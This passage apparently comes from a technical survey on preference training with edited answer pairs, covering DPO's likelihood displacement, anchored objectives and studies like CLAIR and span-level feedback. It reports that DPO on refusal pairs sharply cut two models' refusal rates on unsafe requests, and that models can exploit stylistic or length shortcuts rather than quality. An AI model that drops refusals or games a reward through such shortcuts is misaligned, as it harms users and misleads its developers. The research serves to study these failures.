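Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their proof, the same reward model, with the same correction and the same test results, leads to four different outcomes depending on which chat model developers train with it. The chat model may improve, improve but acquire another bias, replace one bias with another without improving, or get worse because the correction removed something useful.

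Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that five lowered the quality of answers in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the answers of trained or selected models, but the studies did not check whether other biases had grown. For the remaining 13, the studies did not measure the effect on those answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two chat models from different families, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The RRM experiments measured length and one planted phrase in the resulting answers, but not confidence or sycophancy.

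## Edited answers as preference pairs

Language models or simple rules made most of the edited pairs for reward models. People can also make such pairs by correcting a model's answers. The corrected answer becomes the chosen one, the original becomes the rejected one, and the model trains on the pair. For example, a program that drafts medical notes wrote "chest pain" for a patient who had told the doctor the pain was gone. The note's editor changed this to "Denies chest pain." The added word reverses the meaning, so the two versions are nearly a minimal pair.

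Choosing the better of two separately written answers can be hard when each has its own strengths. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, note that one translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful, and cite earlier research in which people ranked pairs of translations less consistently than they rated single ones. An editor who corrects a translation has already decided what was wrong with it, so no separate judgment is needed. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, divide the difference between two answers into what people prefer, spurious features correlated with it, and random variation in wording. A correction that changes nothing else should remove most of the last two from the difference.

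However, the corrected answer is always the preferred one, so training also rewards the editors' habits. The sexism data has the same weakness, because all of its edits ran in one direction.

### Where people do the editing

Yu and colleagues worked with models that describe pictures and often mention things that aren't there. Annotators corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each, most often to objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%). After training on the pairs of original and corrected answers, a 13-billion-parameter model made errors in 55.5% of its answers to 146 test prompts, down from 74.7%. Fine-tuning on an existing set of questions about pictures had already lowered the rate to 65.1%, so the corrections account for only part of the drop. But that fine-tuning did not reduce the share of answers with invented objects,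 which fell from 34.3% to 21.9% only after training on the corrections.

Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrected answers reduced errors about as much as roughly 2,000 ranked pairs from another project. This is encouraging, but the two datasets differed in ways besides whether people edited or ranked the answers.

Translators routinely correct machine translations before publication. Berger and colleagues used 7,000 of these corrections for German and 9,290 for Russian to compare ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected translations with preference training on pairs of original and corrected translations. The preference training used a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two versions. The table shows scores from an automatic quality measure.

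| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected translations | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference training only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the text it was supposed to translate. Preference training did little to fix this because it mainly changes which of two answers is more likely, and both can remain unlikely. After fine-tuning had taught the model the task, training on the pairs improved it slightly more. More than half of the Russian translations had needed no correction, so they contained no preference to learn from.

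The medical notes come from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023). Doctors and scribes corrected the notes as part of their normal work, with no special instructions, which produced 1,279 edited summaries for training. Correcting a draft keeps the result much closer to the model's version than writing from scratch does. The edits changed about 6% of the words, while summaries people wrote from scratch differed from the model's version in about 46% of the words.

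The largest of these collections, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 14,461 answers that people edited in response to written feedback from other annotators. The researchers used the edits to train a separate editing model, not to teach a chat model to prefer the corrected answers. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Human edits keep most of the original words, so copying the original matches most of the training text. The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or an unedited answer. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning answers unchanged.

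The edits in *HelpSteer3* also show how an editor's habits could become a shortcut. Edited programming answers were 35% longer on average, probably because the editors added comments and handled more cases. If developers used these edits as preference pairs, the preferred answer would tend to be the longer one.

Meta also used human revisions to develop its Llama 3.1 models. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, note that Meta's process seems to have aimed at large quality improvements rather than minimal changes.

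### How DPO can make the better answer less likely

DPO puts its own scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score depends on how much training has changed the answer's probability:

score(y) = β · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability before training, and β is a scale. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( score(chosen) − score(rejected) )

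where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). As with reward models, only the difference between the scores matters, so the loss can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses a larger proportion of its probability.

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.10 and β is 1. The loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the chosen answer falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01, the difference in scores is log 5 and the loss drops to 0.18. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen to 0.20 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.04. In the first case, the two answers together lose 0.14 of probability, which must go to answers that nobody compared.

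The logarithm also makes it easier to lower the loss by suppressing the rejected answer. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.05 and the rejected one 0.01, taking 0.001 from the rejected answer reduces the loss about five times as much as adding 0.001 to the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this imbalance lets rejected answers dominate training. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that if no answer appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, the loss can reach its minimum while nearly all the probability goes to answers outside the training data. Changing β affects how quickly training reaches this outcome but doesn't rule it out.

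Similar answers make the problem worse. A language model computes an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the words before it. The two answers are identical up to the first edited word, so the probabilities of those shared words cancel in DPO's comparison. After that, even words that appear in both answers follow slightly different text, so DPO raises their probabilities in one answer and lowers them in the other. Because the model represents the two texts almost identically, lowering one answer's probability tends to lower the other's too.

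Berger and colleagues observed this kind of link between corrected and uncorrected German translations. Fine-tuning on only the corrected ones made both more likely, while preference training alone made both less likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the chosen answer's probability. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely. Their explanation resembles the way shared features cancel in a reward model. Training moves the model towards whatever distinguishes "No" from "Never". Both words are negative, so negation largely cancels, and the remaining difference may favour "Yes".

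The same thing can happen with safety training whose only purpose is to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of answers to such requests, labelled refusals as better than other answers, and used a reward model to rank answers of the same type. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, because the models already refused most of the requests. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Google's Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

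Razin and colleagues didn't use edited answers, but their result helps in deciding what to edit. Polishing a refusal produces a pair of two refusals, the kind that caused trouble. Turning a harmful answer into a refusal changes the judgment itself and should be safer, since pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to be less similar in the model's internal activity.

This internal similarity need not match how many words two answers share. Razin and colleagues measure it with the formula

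similarity = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal representations at each position in the chosen and rejected answers. In a standard preference dataset, higher similarity consistently went with a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall, although Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that it would. But the answers in that dataset were written separately, so even the closest pairs may have differed much more than a text and its minimal edit.

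### Keeping the corrected answer likely

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. As Cho and colleagues write it, the loss is

loss = −log σ( score(chosen) − score(rejected) − λ · max(0, −score(chosen)) )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still escape the penalty by making the rejected answer extremely unlikely. Their own method, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, which limits what the model gains by suppressing the rejected answer.

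D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instead use anchored objectives, which set a direction for each answer separately. One of them, APO-zero, pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down:

loss = σ( score(rejected) ) − σ( score(chosen) )

The table shows these losses for the earlier example, with β = 1, λ = 5 and an equal mixture for bounded DPO. Lower is better within each column, but the columns have different scales.

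| Chosen | Rejected | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (start) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.69 | −0.33 |

DPO gives the second and third rows the same loss. DPO-Positive gives them different losses, but its loss is lowest in the last row, where the chosen answer's probability has halved and the rejected answer's has fallen almost to zero. Bounded DPO doesn't reward either outcome in which the chosen answer's probability halves. APO-zero rewards both to some extent, but it scores the second row best.

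The other anchored objective, APO-down, makes both answers less likely, and lowers the rejected one's probability more. This makes sense when the model's usual answers are already better than the chosen one. If people would rate the chosen answer 8 out of 10, the rejected one 6, and the model's usual answers 9, making the chosen answer more likely would make the model worse, even though the preference is correct.

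A simpler remedy is to add ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues warn that, with common settings, this addition pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the preferences may hardly matter. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the addition did stop refusal rates from falling. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest internal similarity (adjusted for length) raised the rates further, but discarding the other 95% would waste most of the editing work if people had edited every answer.

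Developers can also focus training on the words that changed. Yu and colleagues give corrected words five times the weight of the others. If 10 of 100 words changed, the weighting raises the changed words' share of the answer's score from 10% to about 36%. It lowered the error rate only from 57.5% to 55.5%, a difference of about three answers, so ordinary DPO had not failed on these pairs.

Yao and colleagues use a method called SALT, which aligns the original and edited texts word by word. It makes the words the editor kept or added more likely and the words the editor removed less likely. They compared it with DPO on the medical notes, using GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. On a measure of word overlap with the edited notes, SALT scored 0.394, fine-tuning on the edited notes 0.381, and DPO 0.379 at its better setting. They suggest that DPO did worse because it penalises the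 whole rejected note, even though most of its words were fine. The differences are small, but they fit the problem with words after the first edit.

### Does changing little help?

Training on edited answers could give better results because the edit improves the answer or because it keeps the two answers similar. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a method they call CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, revised each answer to make it clearer, more accurate and more engaging. Each original was then paired with its revision, which was labelled as the preferred answer.

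They compared these pairs with two alternatives for the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two Llama answers. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer without seeing Llama's, and its answer was automatically treated as the better one. The second comparison matters most because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the winning answers in the revised pairs, but only the revisions stayed close to Llama's originals.

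The table shows the change in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. It gives the best and average results for the 18 versions of the model saved during training.

| Pairs and training method | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer wins, APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 |
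| Revised answer wins, DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 |
| Judge picks a Llama answer, APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 |
| Judge picks a Llama answer, DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 2.71 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer wins, APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer wins, DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer, fine-tuning only | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

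The headline gain of 7.65 points is the best of 18 results on one version of the test. The average gains are smaller, and training on the same revised pairs with ordinary DPO produced almost no gain on the June version. On a separate test judged by a language model, pairs of Llama answers produced the best result, a gain of 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for revisions with APO-zero.

The comparison with new GPT-4 Turbo answers is more convincing. Preference training on those pairs made the model worse on both versions of the test, but fine-tuning on the winning answers alone improved it. So the winning answers were good enough to learn from, and the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the model can lower its loss by exploiting any difference between the two answers, including differences in style unrelated to quality.

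The revised answers shared 43% of their tokens with the originals, hardly more than the 39% that two of Llama's own answers shared, while the new GPT-4 Turbo answers shared only 24%. The advantage of revisions over judged pairs therefore probably comes more from better winning answers than from greater similarity, and it doesn't show that smaller changes are always better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and that a larger contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen answers.

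In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the size of the change more directly. Four annotators read long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. The same model then rewrote its answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. An answer with five disliked passages produced six versions, counting the original. The researchers could pair the first version with the last, or each version with the next.

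People then compared answers from the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. GPT-4 made a separate, larger set of comparisons.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| People chose between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Only the first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
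| All faults fixed at once | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| One fault fixed per pair, sample of steps | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| One fault fixed per pair, all steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The last method leads ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it wins about 73% of the time. People's ratings only narrowly support this advantage, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

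Making the edits smaller made no detectable difference on its own. With 277 training pairs each, the model trained on single-step edits scored 1620 in the human ratings and the one trained on complete rewrites scored 1612, a gap that would give the single-step model about 51% of wins. GPT-4's judgments slightly favored the model trained on complete rewrites. Using all 1,303 steps added only 14 points in the human ratings, also too little to distinguish from chance.

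Fixing only the first fault also produces nearly minimal pairs, but it worked less well, and the difference was clear in GPT-4's ratings. One likely reason is that the winning answer still contains all the later faults. Another is that these pairs show the model only the first thing each annotator disliked. A sample from the whole chain includes more kinds of correction, and its winning answers are better on average.

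Ordinary DPO sometimes broke down completely on the single-step pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore tried four training methods for each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which was APO-down for all the edited pairs and DPO for the ordinary comparisons. But D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had got their best results on revisions with APO-zero, so developers can't assume that one anchored objective suits every set of edited answers.

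### Cost, long answers and stronger models

Annotators took 455 seconds to compare two answers and highlight the faults in both, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone. Each annotated pair of answers produced an average of 10.4 training pairs, including the comparison itself, or one every 44 seconds of annotation. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against just counting pairs, and their results support this, since using nearly five times as many single-step pairs improved the model very little.

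The time is short partly because people marked the faults and a model did the rewriting. Asking people to write every correction would take longer, unless they were going to correct the text anyway. Translators and clinicians correct text as part of their jobs, so collecting their edits takes little extra work. But these edits cover only tasks in which someone has a reason to fix the output, and a busy professional may leave smaller faults alone.

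Long answers with many faults are difficult for both editors and models. If an editor makes five corrections at once, the pair doesn't show which of them mattered. Splitting the corrections into steps avoids this, but a partly corrected answer may be inconsistent in style or argument, so a step may not improve the answer. CH-Wang and colleagues did not check this by having anyone compare each version with the previous one. Some answers are also unsuitable for editing. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most annotators had rated unhelpful, because these needed complete rewriting, and answers rated perfect, because there was nothing to improve.

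The models in these training experiments were small or are now well behind the strongest ones. CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would improve frontier models. The original form of CLAIR would be harder to apply to frontier models because it relies on a stronger model to write the revisions. A model can instead revise its own answer under human direction, but people still have to notice what is wrong, which gets harder as answers become longer and more expert.

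### Accuracy, style and values

None of the experiments with human edits tests whether corrections improve a model's value judgments. Yu and colleagues' annotators corrected false statements about pictures. Translators and clinicians corrected mistakes and wording in their own fields. *HelpSteer3* might have come closer because it covers general conversation, but its developers removed prompts and answers involving harm, illegal activities, bias or stereotyping. A language model wrote CLAIR's revisions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement.

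The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study could mark a passage as offensive or one-sided, or say that they simply disagreed with it. These reasons involve values, but the study reports only overall Elo scores, which don't separate these complaints from those about errors or wordiness. Most of the questions were about restaurant reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers, so few of the answers may have raised moral issues.

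Editing answers for their values would also bring back the problem of disagreement. The annotators agreed moderately about which of two answers was better, but hardly at all about which exact passages to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues reasonably treat this as variety, since a person who doesn't mark a fault may still accept that it is one. Most readers would probably accept someone else's correction of a clumsy sentence, but if the answer is about abortion or immigration, one annotator's correction could be another's reason to reject it.
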